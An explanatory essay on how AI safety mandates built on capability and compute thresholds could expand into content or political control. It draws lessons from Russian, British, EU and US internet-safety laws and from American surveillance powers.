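# How to keep AI capability thresholds from expanding into content and political control

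## Capability thresholds and the ways a safety mandate expands

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability in an AI model at which stated duties or restrictions begin. If a model can coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus, rather than only explain what a virus is, it falls above such a threshold, and its developer must take extra precautions, such as guarding the model against theft or holding back its release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have internal safety policies built on such thresholds, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Since 2024, the European Union and several American states have passed laws with a similar aim.

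Capability thresholds are meant to prevent catastrophes, but a law that lets officials inspect, delay or restrict an AI model for that reason also gives them leverage they could use for other purposes. They might pressure a developer over what its chatbot tells people about an election, or punish a company that has fallen out with the government. Drafters must guard against such misuse while still covering models that could cause a catastrophe.

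### From a risk to a duty

These rules aim at frontier models, which for most purposes are general-purpose models at or near the best that anyone has built. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, adopt the British government's definition of general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, had earlier limited the term to highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The word "could" is deliberate, since many precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues admit that their wording is too imprecise for a regulation, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still found several rival definitions in use.

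A capability threshold is based on a risk threshold, which is a level of expected harm (probability times severity) that somebody has decided is unacceptable. Older industries state their risk thresholds as numbers. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Estimates of AI risk are not nearly good enough to support such a rule. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions about a model mainly on tests of its abilities.

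For biological weapons, a regulator first decides how large an increase it will accept in the chance that terrorists acquire one. Analysts then lay out the steps a terrorist group would have to complete, and might find that most amateurs fail at growing the agent in a laboratory. The capability threshold would then be the point at which a model gives an amateur enough help, beyond what textbooks and a search engine already offer, to complete that step. This additional help is called uplift, and a later section gives the arithmetic that links it to the original risk. Once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer must take precautions before release, such as securing the model's files and making the model refuse certain requests.

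Outsiders worried about expansion can check each link in the chain. If nobody can trace a duty back through an ability and a pathway to a stated harm, the duty has some other origin. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make it. Which laboratory step defeats most amateurs is a question of fact. An official who wants a stricter rule can get one by influencing either answer, and the public is less likely to notice a change in the factual one. The duty itself also needs watching. The threshold measures ability, not opinion, but a refusal system that blocks questions about pathogens can block other questions just as easily.

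### Why laws count computing power or revenue

Most of the laws use a compute threshold, rather than a capability threshold, to decide whom they cover. This threshold is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure and add a company-size test of $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS.

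Compute thresholds are practical because a developer can forecast its computing needs before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if a finding of danger brought a company under the law, companies would have a reason not to look for danger. They prefer a trigger based on company spending, which their sample text sets at $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Companies change more slowly than models, and a high threshold spares start-ups.

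Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and a threshold based on it can cover too few models or too many. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that it almost certainly fell outside that year's California bill. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to reach frontier ability below the threshold, including further training of a smaller model and extra computing time when the model answers. A fixed threshold also covers more models as compute grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months. At that pace, a threshold that covers only the leading models today will, in about twenty months, cover models with a tenth of the leaders' compute. The law then applies to many more developers without anyone having voted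 to expand it. Researchers disagree about whether to accept these faults. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some defend compute thresholds, some would drop them, and others would keep them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

The more serious weakness of compute thresholds, as far as expansion is concerned, is that an amount of compute is not tied to any particular danger. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators like technical properties because they are easy to define and measure, but that such properties do not correspond to any particular use of concern. A biology threshold limits testing to biology, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is equally compatible with a duty to test for weapons knowledge and a duty to test for political slant, so only the list of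 risks limits the mandate. Triggers based on company size have a different side effect, which is that officials regulate so few companies that they know each one by name. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

### Mission creep and open expansion

Mission creep is the use of a mandate or its tools for purposes other than those that justified it. Scholars of technology law use a closely related term, function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but none had analysed it. It defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing ...". The change is therefore one of kind, though each step looks like a small extension of existing activity. Koops argues that function creep differs from ordinary innovation because people have not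 properly acknowledged that the change calls for discussion.

Koops was writing about data systems, but the test also applies to legal mandates. Suppose a parliament passes a law against AI-assisted biological weapons. Five years later it holds hearings on AI-assisted fraud, publishes a bill, debates it and votes to extend the law to fraud. This expansion is not creep, because the people entitled to change the mandate's purpose did so knowingly and will answer to voters for the result. If the regulator had instead begun fining developers over fraud under the old wording, that would be creep, even if the policy were sensible. An open vote does not guarantee a good law, since a legislature can debate censorship thoroughly and still enact it.

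Koops's remedy for creep, as Kornweitz summarises it in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, is to assess a system regularly and, where its use has shifted, either argue publicly for the change or adjust the system. Kornweitz thinks this treats as an exception what is normal for algorithmic systems, since their makers build them to be repurposed. Kornweitz also points out that European data law ties personal data to the purpose of its collection, but that security agencies can override this limit in the name of national security. The second objection is especially relevant to AI thresholds, which governments often justify on national-security grounds, and a drafter who accepts it will plan for creep as the default.

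Dutch border policing shows how ordinary the expansion of a mandate can be. *Mobility, control and technology in border areas* (Dekkers, 2019) describes a smart camera system that the Dutch border force introduced in August 2012 to help select vehicles for immigration checks. From January 2016, the force could also use it for crime control. Drawing on earlier research, Dekkers lists the conditions under which this tends to happen: no clear policy on the technology's use, an unmet demand, small first steps that set a precedent, a tool that can do more than its current job, and a political change that provides a reason to expand its use. A government laboratory for testing AI models has such a tool from its first day, because staff who can question a model about pathogens can also question it about any other subject.

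### Five routes of expansion

A safeguard that closes one route to expansion may leave others open, so it helps to sort cases by route. Scholars of the European Union already sort the growth of its powers this way. Le Taurillon's *Where does competence creep come from?* lists six sources identified by the scholar Garben, including court rulings, non-binding "soft law" and aid packages with conditions. Five routes account for most of the ways an AI safety mandate can expand. The examples are fictional.

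1. Broad words in the original text. A law covers any model that could cause "serious harm to public order", and the regulator applies it to a chatbot that explains how to organise a strike.
2. A new official interpretation. An agency with a mandate over "biological threats" issues guidance that counts doubts about vaccines as one.
3. Amendment. A late clause in a budget bill adds "social cohesion" to a list that had held only weapons and cyberattacks.
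4. Reuse of a tool built for another purpose. The laboratory that tests models for weapons knowledge scores their answers on immigration, at a ministry's request.
5. Informal pressure without a legal order. An official phones a developer whose model is awaiting a safety review and mentions how much the minister disliked its jokes about him.

Only the amendment route can also be open expansion. It is open if legislators knew what they were adding and debated it, which is why the clause in the example is hidden in a budget bill. The routes also differ in the evidence they leave for a court or a journalist. Broad wording and amendments appear in the statute book, and guidance is usually public. Reuse of a testing laboratory may appear only in the agency's own records, and a phone call may leave no record.

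One step often makes the next easier. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* describes several mechanisms, including the "is-ought heuristic", the habit of inferring from a rule's existence that the rule is right. For example, developers might go along with an informal request for a year, after which guidance records it as accepted practice and an amendment makes it law. Each stage would meet less resistance than the final version would have met at the start. The later sections therefore label each case with its route, and some cases have several labels.

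Better engineering will not stop a safety mandate from expanding. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for tracing AI agents in China, considers the risk that a tracing power meant for serious crime will spread to minor infractions. It concludes that no technical protocol can solve this and turns to institutions that would make such creep detectable and reversible. That goal is more modest than prevention and probably more realistic.

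### Content control and political control

Expansion of an AI safety mandate matters most when it leads to content control or political control. Content control is official influence over which lawful ideas or information a model may express. Political control is the use of a safety or security power to reward, punish or steer a developer for reasons unrelated to measured risk. The fictional guidance on vaccines is content control, and it would bind every developer. A government that stalls one company's safety review because the founder gave money to the opposition is exercising political control, even if it doesn't care what the company's model tells people. The phone call about the minister's jokes involves both kinds of control.

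The pull towards content control is strong because AI models produce words. Cato Institute (2024), writing from a free-speech standpoint, suggested that perhaps the greatest panic over AI concerns its power to advance viewpoints that someone has designated as harmful. In 2023, the safety researchers Anderljung and colleagues listed highly persuasive, personalised disinformation alongside new biochemical weapons as examples of dangerous capabilities. Whether disinformation belongs on that list is a hard question, discussed in its own section, but a regulator using the list would have had authority over persuasion from the start.

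A safety mandate can become a tool of political control without any change to its text. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) distinguishes function creep, in which a system takes on more than its original job, from a drift in which its official role stays the same but its direction changes. An AI regulator could keep the same list of capabilities and the same tests for years while choosing its targets by a different standard. Checking only for additions to the list would not detect this change.

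### Dangers that a narrow rule misses

A tight rule, with few listed risks, high numerical limits and little discretion, is harder to expand but can miss a real catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom gave this as a reason for vetoing California's S.B. 1047 in 2024, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. There was some basis for the worry, since researchers had already set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues cite that result but leave narrow models out of their definition of frontier AI because more targeted rules would suit such models better, an approach that works only if somebody writes those rules.

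Testing models one at a time can also miss risks that arise when models are used together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly skilled autonomous agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model trained on hazardous biological data. Each might pass a threshold test alone, but together they could pose a serious risk. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues more broadly that policy should have defined the frontier by what systems do in actual use rather than by inputs such as training compute and chip performance. Even a carefully drafted closed list omits anything its drafters did not foresee.

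These two failures are hard to compare. Overreach usually comes in small steps that a court or a later legislature can in principle undo, although Koops counts ratchet effects, changes that move easily in only one direction, among the concepts related to function creep. Nobody can undo a biological attack that has killed thousands of people. That is a good argument for some breadth, but it has no natural stopping point. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify one more extension, and an official who wants the extension for other reasons can make the same argument. A rule can cover many ways a model might help someone build a biological weapon and still restrict little lawful speech, because the harm stays fixed, but a rule that is vague about which harms count can restrict far more.

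## How internet safety laws came to cover more speech

Governments have restricted dangerous material online for more than two decades, long enough to trace how such powers grow. Their approaches and results have been very different. Russia and Britain began by restricting child abuse images, the European Union included elections in its law from the start, and American officials applied pressure without any statute.

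### Russia: from child protection to war reporting

On 28 July 2012 President Putin signed a law creating a national blacklist of websites, presented as a measure to protect children. *New Rules for Internet* (Richter, 2012) explains that federal agencies could list three categories of material without going to court: child pornography, the production and distribution of drugs, and methods of suicide. Listing anything else required a court decision. Roskomnadzor, the media and telecoms regulator, kept the list. A site's host had 24 hours to warn the owner, who had another 24 hours to delete the page. If the page stayed up, internet providers had to block it or risk losing their licences.

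The blacklist blocked lawful sites almost immediately. The Moscow Times' *State Illegally Blocked 85,000 Websites, Study Says* (2013) reports a count by the watchdog Rublacklist.net, which judged that 98 percent of the sites blocked in the first year were blocked without a valid reason. Most of these were blocked through technical clumsiness, because about 83,000 sites happened to share the 741 IP addresses that the state had blocked.

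A new Article 15.3, dated 28 December 2013, extended blocking to political speech. It let the Prosecutor General or a deputy, without going to court, order the blocking of calls for riots, "extremist activities" and unauthorised public gatherings. *Blocking Internet Allowed without Court Decision* (Richter, 2014) records that the bill had its first reading on 17 December and its last on 20 December. The English text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, shows that providers had to block a page immediately and its owner learned of it afterwards, whereas the owner of a page about drugs got a warning first.

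Eleven weeks later, on 14 March 2014, Roskomnadzor blocked three opposition sites: grani.ru, kasparov.ru and ej.ru. Prosecutors objected to coverage that approved of protests over the trials that followed a 2012 demonstration in Moscow, and to a pamphlet urging Crimeans not to surrender. The notices named whole sites rather than pages, so the owners could not tell what to remove. Kasparov.ru replaced a picture it guessed was the problem and asked for access to be restored, but received no reply.

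In *OOO Flavus and Others v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found that the prosecutors had identified no passage inviting anyone to a planned event. They had expanded the law by interpretation, reading sympathy as a call to attend. The law's wording made this easy because it listed forbidden subjects without setting a threshold of harm. Any breach of the rules on public events was enough, however trivial, and prosecutors did not have to show a risk of disorder.

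In November 2017, according to Richter, legislators added all material from "undesirable organisations", along with information that helps people reach it. *False information amendments made* (Richter, 2019) reports that in March 2019 they added false "socially significant" information that threatens life, health, property, public order or infrastructure. The 2019 amendment looks like a safety rule, since a false report about a power station could hurt people, but it also made prosecutors the judges of what is true.

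*Novaya Gazeta and Others v. Russia* (2025), another judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes how the Russian authorities used that kind of power during the invasion of Ukraine. On 26 February 2022 they ordered the newspaper to take down the statement that Russia had started full-scale hostilities, which they called "untrue information of public significance". The Ministry of Defence had said otherwise. On 4 March both houses of parliament and the president enacted criminal penalties for "false information" about the army within a single working day. By May 2024 the monitoring group OVD-Info had counted 935 criminal cases over anti-war statements. A September 2025 copy of Roskomnadzor's *The Unified Register* lists 14 kinds of content that providers must block under these provisions, up from three in 2013. The list includes calls for sanctions on Russia and offers of fake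 documents.

The blocking now extends to whole services. Russia first restricted Telegram and WhatsApp calls in August 2025, officially to combat phone fraud, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026). *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (Domańska, 2026) reports that the government had blocked Telegram almost completely by April 2026.

The 2012 child-protection law created a regulator with a list and required providers to obey it, so legislators then needed only to add categories. The law doesn't fully explain the expansion, because a government with a secure majority could have passed the 2013 law from scratch, and Richter notes that the Ministry of Justice already kept a blacklist of extremist material based on court decisions. Legislators added the categories mostly by published amendment, so Koops's test for creep, which depends on whether people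 acknowledged the change, applies to less of the Russian case than one might expect.

No Russian institution stopped this expansion. The Moscow courts checked only that the prosecutor had the discretion and had used it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the three sites six years after Russia blocked them, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

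### Britain: a reused filter and a list that Parliament cut

British internet providers began blocking child abuse images though no law required it. From 2004 BT ran a system known as Cleanfeed, which stopped its customers from reaching web addresses on a list kept by a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT use the same system to block Newzbin2, a site for pirated films that had moved offshore and changed its name after losing an earlier case.

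On 28 July 2011 Mr Justice Arnold granted the order, the first of its kind against an internet provider, according to Meale's *NewzBin2* (2011). A summary of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc* gives as one of his reasons that BT had advertised its ability to prevent other abuse of its network, and so could not now deny having it. This matters to anyone who builds a safety tool, because once the capability exists, they can no longer refuse a demand to use it by saying they lack it.

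This is a nearly pure example of the reuse route, but a mild one. Parliament had given the courts power to make such orders in 2003, before Cleanfeed existed, so the purpose was not new. BT argued that the order would breach freedom of expression because no law clearly provided for it. IRIS Merlin reports that the judge disagreed, finding the order proportionate and foreseeable from the statute. He had also found that lawful use of the site was minimal. Distributing pirated films was already illegal, so the order was not content control. The same judge went further in 2014, when he granted the owner of Cartier similar orders against sites selling counterfeits, although Parliament had passed no equivalent provision for trade marks. Even then, someone had to persuade a judge about particular sites before the blocking started.

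As introduced in 2022, the Online Safety Bill required the largest platforms to assess the risks that some legal material posed to adults, and to state in their terms of service how they would treat it. Critics called these the "legal but harmful" duties and expected platforms to delete lawful posts to stay out of trouble. Carnegie UK's *Online Safety Bill and the “harmful but legal” debate* (2022) answers that the bill did not require platforms to remove any of this material, and quotes a critic's admission that platforms could have "opted to do nothing". That is right about the text, but a company facing large fines under the same legislation still has a reason to delete what the regulator seems to dislike.

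The government dropped the clauses before the bill became law, under pressure from opponents inside and outside Parliament. No court was involved. On 29 November 2022 the responsible minister, Donelan (2022), in *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, told the Commons that the protections for adults had to strike the right balance with free speech. The replacement, which Carnegie UK describes as a "triple shield", kept the duty to remove illegal content, added a duty on platforms not to act against users except under their own published terms, and gave adults tools to filter what they see.

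The act still covers some legal material through its provisions on children. Platforms must shield children from lawful content such as pornography and the promotion of suicide. Since July 2025 this has required age checks, so adults must also prove their age to see some lawful material. The list of priority offences, the crimes that platforms must actively guard against, has also grown. Ministers can add to it through regulations that Parliament approves but does not amend. In January 2026 they added cyberflashing and encouraging serious self-harm, both of which were already crimes. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all AI chatbots under the act's duties on illegal content.

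### The European Union: broad from the first day

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covered political speech from the start. Article 34 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess a set of "systemic risks", and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Platforms that fail to do either can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The listed risks include illegal content and, in the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The act does not define civic discourse, and a negative effect on it need not involve anything illegal.

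The European Commission then filled the gap through interpretation. Its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) set out how platforms should reduce risks to elections. The guidelines are not binding, but they are hard to ignore in practice because the Commission said that platforms which did not follow them must prove that their own measures worked equally well.

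In July 2025, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the EU's Digital Services Act a censorship law. They said the European Commission uses the threat of fines to make platforms suppress lawful political speech, and that Americans' posts are removed too because most platforms apply one set of rules worldwide. The Commission replies that the act does not require any platform to remove lawful content. Article 34 of the act also lists harm to freedom of expression among the risks that companies must assess.

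The Commission is right that the act contains no power to order the removal of a lawful post, but critics are also right that an official can invoke a phrase as loose as "civic discourse". Commissioner Thierry Breton did so in August 2024, when he wrote publicly to Elon Musk, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, to remind him of the platform's duties on harmful content. The Commission said afterwards that it had not approved the letter's timing or wording, and Breton left office the next month.

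Formal enforcement has been narrower than the wording would allow. On 17 December 2024, as *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections* records, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks. Romania's constitutional court had just annulled a presidential vote, and the Commission was concerned about coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommendations and undeclared political advertising, which are matters of conduct more than opinion. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* finds "a sobering picture" of how well the act protected the Romanian, German and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. So far, there is at least as much evidence that the election clause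 does too little as that it silences people. The clause is still a concern for drafters, because its narrow enforcement so far depends on the officials who apply it.

### The United States: pressure without an order

The First Amendment would bar most of the laws described so far, so American officials who want less of some kind of speech have tended to ask private companies to restrict it. The legal question is when a request becomes an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) distinguishes attempts to "convince", which the Constitution allows, from attempts to "coerce".

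The rule against officials coercing others to suppress speech goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission had pressed distributors not to carry books it found objectionable. The Supreme Court applied it again on 30 May 2024 in *NRA v. Vullo*, where Justice Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (quoted in Free Speech Center at MTSU's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*). According to the National Rifle Association, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's Department of Financial Services, told the insurer Lloyd's in a closed meeting that she would go easy on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court of appeals had considered her actions one at a time and found none of them clearly unlawful. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech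 Case* (2024) stresses that the justices considered them together, with the meeting as context for the rest. Official conduct breaks the rule if a reasonable person, seeing it in context, would understand it as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

Four weeks later, the Court reached what looks like a very different result in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Two states and five social media users had sued federal officials for allegedly pushing platforms to suppress posts, many of them about COVID-19 and elections. The Court threw out the case by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. According to Howe's *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*, Justice Barrett's majority opinion found no "concrete link" between the restrictions and the officials' actions. The platforms had their own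 reasons to moderate. Justice Alito dissented because he thought the pressure was subtler than in *Vullo* but no less coercive.

*Vullo* states a strong rule, but *Murthy* makes it hard for people whose speech disappears to invoke it, because they must trace their loss to a particular official. A steady stream of polite emails may not leave the evidence they need, as a crude threat would. Winning on the principle also doesn't guarantee a remedy. In July 2025 the court of appeals held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. If an official pressured an AI developer over its model's answers, the developer would be much better placed to prove it than any user, but it might be reluctant to do so with a safety review pending.

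### What separates the cases

All four governments worked through intermediaries (a host, an internet provider, a platform or an insurer). Intermediaries risk a penalty if they resist and gain little by defending a stranger's speech. BT fought the studios in court, but it had its own network and costs to protect. If the rule is also vague, a cautious company will usually restrict more than the rule requires, and the state never has to issue an order that a court could review.

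The best defence of some of this growth is that the harms were new or newly visible. Nobody drafting a law on child abuse images in 2004 could have planned for apps that recommend self-harm videos to teenagers, or for fake accounts that push a candidate up a recommendation feed. Elected bodies did their job by debating these harms and acting on them. If they had been unable to extend the law, children would have been left unprotected. Proposed laws can also be narrowed, as the British bill was when ministers dropped its most contested clauses after a public dispute.

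That defence is sound for Britain, but it can't rest on the vote alone, because Russia's parliament voted too. The lower house passed all three readings of the 2013 extension on two days, and all three readings of the 2022 penalties on a single day. The difference is that opponents in Britain could publish their objections, win the next vote or take the government before a judge who might rule against it. In Russia, the first people silenced under the new powers included those who would have objected.

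Independent courts mattered most, and the timing and depth of their review mattered as much as their existence. In the Newzbin2 case, a judge heard the provider before the blocking began and asked whether the order was proportionate. Russian judges reviewed blocking only after it had begun, and asked only whether the prosecutor had acted within his powers. The European Court of Human Rights thought the breadth of Article 15.3 had made a real challenge difficult, "if not impossible". Courts can do little when a statute gives them no standard to apply. In the European Court case, ARTICLE 19 and other free-expression groups proposed minimum standards for any blocking power. An independent body should make the order, affected parties should be able to take part beforehand and challenge it afterwards, and anyone who encounters the block should be able to see its legal basis. These standards would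 apply fairly easily to orders against AI models.

Even good courts are slow, and governments can ignore them when they do act quickly. The NRA waited six years for its ruling. By the time the Strasbourg court ruled on the three opposition sites, the Russian parliament had already added the "false information" clause to the same article. Novaya Gazeta obtained an interim order from the court within days in March 2022, but Russia ignored it. Judge Pavli, who sat in that case, asked in a separate opinion whether the court had sounded the alarm over Russia "loudly enough, and early enough" (McGonagle, 2025, *New judgment finds systematic violations of freedom of expression and media freedom*).

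## How surveillance powers spread beyond terrorism and serious crime

The use of surveillance laws is better documented than the use of internet safety laws, because legislators have often required agencies to publish how many times they used a power and sometimes for what purpose. Three American powers and one British power are documented well enough to compare the wording of the statute with its daily use. The public mostly heard about these powers as tools against terrorists and serious criminals. Only some of the statutes limited them to those purposes, and officials found ways around the limits that existed.

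### Section 215 and the phone records

In 1998 Congress allowed the FBI to seek certain business records through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret and usually hears only from the government. The law covered hotels, storage facilities, car rental firms and carriers such as airlines. The FBI also had to present "specific and articulable facts" suggesting that the person the records concerned was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, extended the law from these businesses' records to "any tangible things" and no longer required the FBI to suspect a particular person.

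In March 2006 Congress tried to tighten the section by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Two months later, government lawyers used the word "relevant" to justify collecting nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or PCLOB (2014), a federal watchdog, has reconstructed their argument.

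The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting the telephone records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone. When the press exposed a related programme in December 2005, the telephone companies grew nervous, and the government sought a court order to compel their help. Its lawyers argued that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others, and that analysts could find them only by searching the whole collection. They concluded, "All of the metadata collected is thus relevant". A judge approved the application on 24 May 2006 without writing an opinion.

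The public learned of the programme on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. By then the court had renewed it repeatedly. The first judicial opinion explaining its legal basis came that August, seven years after the first order. The power had expanded through a new interpretation of the law, which clearly meets Koops's test for creep. Congress debated the wording of Section 215 through the winter of 2005–06 with no public mention of how the executive planned to use it.

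The U.S. government defended its bulk collection of phone records in *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013). The records showed who called whom and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could search them only for counterterrorism, and only from a "seed" number that they had reason to link to a terrorist group. Fewer than 300 numbers qualified in 2012. The paper argued that the same reasoning would not cover medical or library records, because call records are unusual in how they connect to one another. It also said that all members of Congress had been able to learn of the programme before they renewed the law.

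PCLOB accepted that officials had acted in good faith and saw no sign of serious deliberate misuse. But it concluded, by three votes to two, that the statute did not authorise the programme. The majority thought the government had redefined "relevant" in a way that was "circular, unlimited in scope". Rules about searching did not fix this, because Congress had used the word to limit what the government could acquire. The search rules were also looser than a reader might infer from the figure of 300. Analysts could follow contacts three steps out from each seed, so if every number had 100 contacts, a single seed would lead to about a million numbers. The board could not find one case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

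In May 2015 a federal appeals court called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", as quoted by the digital rights group EFF. The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection and required every order to name a "specific selection term", such as a telephone number. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for those connected to a suspect.

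That ended blanket collection, but the remaining programme was still large. In 2018 the government obtained more than 434 million call records, some of them duplicates, by targeting 11 people, according to the trade publication FCW. PCLOB later put the cost at over $100 million in three years and described recurring errors. Setzer (2020) reports in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the programme led to one significant investigation between 2015 and 2019. The NSA ended the programme in 2019.

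In March 2020 the PATRIOT Act wording expired for new investigations and the 1998 wording returned, which covers four kinds of business and requires specific facts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) identifies no orders under the restored wording from 2023 to 2025. The narrower wording may not be the only reason, because agents who lose one broad power can turn to another. The FBI issued between about 8,900 and 11,200 national security letters in each of those years. These letters demand telephone, credit or bank records without a judge's approval, and the information must be relevant to a national security investigation.

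### Section 213 and secret searches

Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act let investigators search a home or office and tell the owner afterwards. A judge first had to find reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice would have an "adverse result", such as the destruction of evidence or serious harm to an investigation. The section covered evidence of any federal "criminal offense", whether or not it involved terrorism.

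Since 2006 the law has required the Administrative Office of the US Courts to publish yearly figures, which combine requests for new warrants with requests to extend the delay.

| Fiscal year | Requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

The Justice Department answered that courts had allowed delayed notice in ordinary criminal cases long before 2001, and that Section 213 merely gave them a uniform standard. At a Senate hearing in 2009, Assistant Attorney General David Kris said the power was meant for criminal cases, so its use against drug dealers did not surprise him. Senator Russ Feingold replied that the government had not sold it to the American people that way.

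Kris was right that the law's text covered drug cases without any reinterpretation, and Feingold was right that supporters had spoken of the risk of tipping off terrorists during the debate. The original wording was broad enough to allow the expansion. Only the public's impression of the law's purpose narrowed it, and that impression doesn't bind a judge. The published figures showed the gap between this impression and how the powers were used, but requests almost tripled in the three years shown, so publicity alone was a weak restraint.

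### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, enacted in 2008, let intelligence agencies obtain the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Instead, the surveillance court approved the program's rules once a year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 268,590 in 2023. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search its share of the collection for that person's name.

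Such a search had to be reasonably likely to retrieve "foreign intelligence information" or, until 2024, evidence of a crime. The FBI broke this rule more than 278,000 times between 2020 and early 2022, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*. The people it searched for included Black Lives Matter protesters, participants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, journalists and campaign donors. The surveillance court called the problem "persistent and widespread".

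A court opinion released in May 2023 gives the FBI's reasons in two of these cases. Staff had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 to see whether the bureau had terrorism-related information on them, though they had no specific grounds to expect any. An analyst had also searched for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign, on the theory that foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough foreign ties to justify a search. In both cases, staff used a tool built for foreign intelligence to run general background checks. The searches covered people from both ends of politics, which looks more like careless habit than political control, but an official who wanted to examine a party's donors could have used the same tool.

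Searches for Americans then fell sharply. The official count for 2021 was almost three million, though more than half came from a single effort to identify possible victims of foreign hackers. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, gives 119,383 for 2022, 57,094 for 2023, 5,518 for 2024 and 7,413 for 2025. The first big drop followed a change to the FBI's software, which stopped including Section 702 data in searches unless the user chose to include it. In April 2024 Congress wrote this default into law with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. The act also required a written justification and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before each search for an American, and it banned most searches intended only to find evidence of a crime.

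Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real figure might be much higher. Untracked searches are unlikely to explain all of such a large drop, though. ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to technical and policy controls, and to caution among staff applying the new rules.

The same 2024 act also broadened the power. It expanded the definition of foreign intelligence information to include information about international trafficking in drugs that drive overdose deaths. In February 2025 the surveillance court refused the government's first application to use Section 702 for this purpose, because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not set out a strict enough standard for information about Americans. The court approved a corrected version in April. The act also extended the duty to assist to "any other service provider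 who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants. Goitein says this brought in a "dizzying range" of companies and organisations. Congress voted for both changes in public, so they count as open expansion, but members who wanted the bill's new safeguards had to accept the wider power too.

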